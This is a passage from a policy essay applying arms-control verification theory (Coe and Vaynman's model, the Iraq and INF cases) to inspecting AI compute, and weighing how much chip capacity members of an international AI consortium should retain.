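Better inspection can reduce uncertainty and costs less than an arms race, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

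In their model, a state decides in each period whether to work secretly on a weapon. Leaving out the discount on future gains, it complies if

(a + d × (1 − a)) × S ≥ a × G − k

where a is the chance that the secret work succeeds in that period, d is the chance that inspectors detect it if it does not, S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. Suppose that S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. A state with a 5 per cent chance of success complies if the chance of detection is at least 3 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the required figure is 31 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is 57.

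A more latent state therefore has to accept more intrusive inspection. Suppose any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose too many secrets. A deal would then be possible with a state that had a 20 per cent chance of success, but not with one that had 30 per cent. Limiting latency and inspecting it are partly substitutes, so a consortium that let its members keep large dormant programmes would need to inspect them more closely.

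Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Saddam's opponents, so he had reason to fear inspectors even with no active weapons programme to hide. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

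The 1987 treaty banning US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provided for verification while limiting what inspectors could learn. Washington had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The final arrangements protected sensitive sites and included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. For AI, the network taps and electrical-current sensors now in development are similarly meant to confirm what kind of work a machine is doing without revealing the model or the data.

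The trade-off could still be worse for AI, because an inspector with access to a cluster might copy its model weights, which could be the most valuable thing in the building, whereas a missile inspector cannot remove the missile. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that contain few military secrets, and note that the 2015 Iran deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants but no military bases. Commercial ownership helps less with data centres than with nuclear plants, because cloud companies may handle intelligence work and hospital records in the same halls. An agreement that exempted military data centres would protect some of those secrets but leave a large gap, because the exempt chips could train any model.

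Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem if both sides trusted it to report violations and nothing else. That trust would be hard to establish after Iraq in the 1990s and the strikes on Iran. They also expect open societies to find it easier to monitor each other from outside. China would probably learn more about American data centres from the press than the United States would learn about Chinese ones, so the two would want different amounts of inspection. Timing may also matter, since Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a rival can make agreement possible, and that states which expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

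### How much capacity to leave

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would destroy existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. They estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models, and relies on inspection and enforcement to deal with the shorter breakout time.

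Members of a consortium would have another reason to keep some capacity, because the consortium might collapse or the states that controlled it might use it against the other members. Forethought itself lists the concentration of power among its main worries about an international project. The 1946 committee also treated spare capacity as insurance. It wanted a strategic balance of plants to survive if the authority, or even the United Nations, collapsed.

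A dormant programme protects a country better against the consortium's collapse than against its abuse of power. If the consortium broke up, a country would mainly need to keep its AI services running, for which older models and ordinary data centres would be enough. If the consortium turned against a member, that member would have to restart its programme while facing an opponent that might already have AGI and could try to disable its machines. Powers inside the consortium, such as a kill switch or a share of the divided weights, would protect it more than a few thousand idle chips. Members without such powers, including most of the world's countries, would have the strongest case for keeping some AI capacity of their own, although it might not protect them.

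An agreement could limit the danger by giving members capacity that is useful only when they combine it. Suppose the eight founders other than the United States could each keep 10,000 chips connected closely enough for one large training run. In the earlier example without efficiency gains, each would need about four years to repeat the largest run of 2025. If all eight pooled their chips, they could do it in about six months, plus the time to connect the machines. Breakout by a single government would therefore be slow and visible, but a group that agreed the consortium had failed would still have a workable alternative.

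Like any limit on chips, the allowance would have to shrink as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, it would fall to about 370 connected chips for each founder after three years. Members could keep many more chips for running permitted models, but inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had linked them together. The scheme also depends on the eight being able to act together against an American-led consortium, which is doubtful while several of them rely on the United States for their defence.

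If a consortium's main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, the case for tightly limiting large clusters seems stronger than the case for letting members keep ample capacity as insurance, because one successful breakout could defeat that purpose for everyone. If the consortium has weak internal checks, the case for insurance is stronger. Governments would therefore have to settle who controls the kill switches and the model weights before they could sensibly decide how many chips to give up. They would also need to agree on what counts as failure or abuse, since a member that wanted to leave for its own reasons would probably claim one or the other.
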